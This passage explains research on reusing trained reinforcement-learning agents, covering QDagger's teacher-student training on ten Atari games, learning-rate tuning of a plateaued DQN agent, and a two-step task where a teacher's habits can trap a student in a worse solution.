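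To test reuse, they trained agents with DQN on ten Atari games for 400 million frames each, then used these agents as teachers for new students that played only 10 million frames. Their method, QDagger, trains the student on the teacher's stored data and encourages it to choose the teacher's actions, then gradually withdraws this guidance. QDagger's students outscored their teachers in 75% of runs. Students with no teacher reached only about 39% of the teachers' level in the same number of frames. None of the five other reuse methods they tested surpassed the teachers within 10 million frames.

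In another experiment, a DQN agent had almost stopped improving after 200 million frames. Agarwal and colleagues lowered its learning rate, and after one million more frames its score was 50% higher. An observer could easily have taken the plateau for a local optimum and retrained the agent from scratch, when changing one setting was enough. A similar change might also have improved OpenAI Five without retraining it from scratch.

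Reuse also worked when the new agent had a different design. A larger network with a stronger learning algorithm, started from a DQN agent, performed nearly as well after 50 million frames as the same design trained from scratch for 100 million. The 50 million frames exclude those used to train the DQN agent, so the comparison is fair only if that agent already exists.

These results are mainly about speed. The reused agents stayed ahead throughout the experiments, but a fresh agent could still overtake them later, as Rerun overtook OpenAI Five. The ten games did not include Montezuma's Revenge or Pitfall, where a teacher's habit of avoiding danger could keep a student from finding the better solution.

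In the two-step task, a teacher that always chooses A would give its student a p close to 1, well inside the basin of the worse solution. A new agent with a random p would have a two-thirds chance of learning "always B". Withdrawing the teacher's guidance then would not help, because the student's own gradient would keep it at A. The case for reusing an old agent is therefore strongest when its strategy is sound and still improving, or when a new agent could not reach its level within the available budget.
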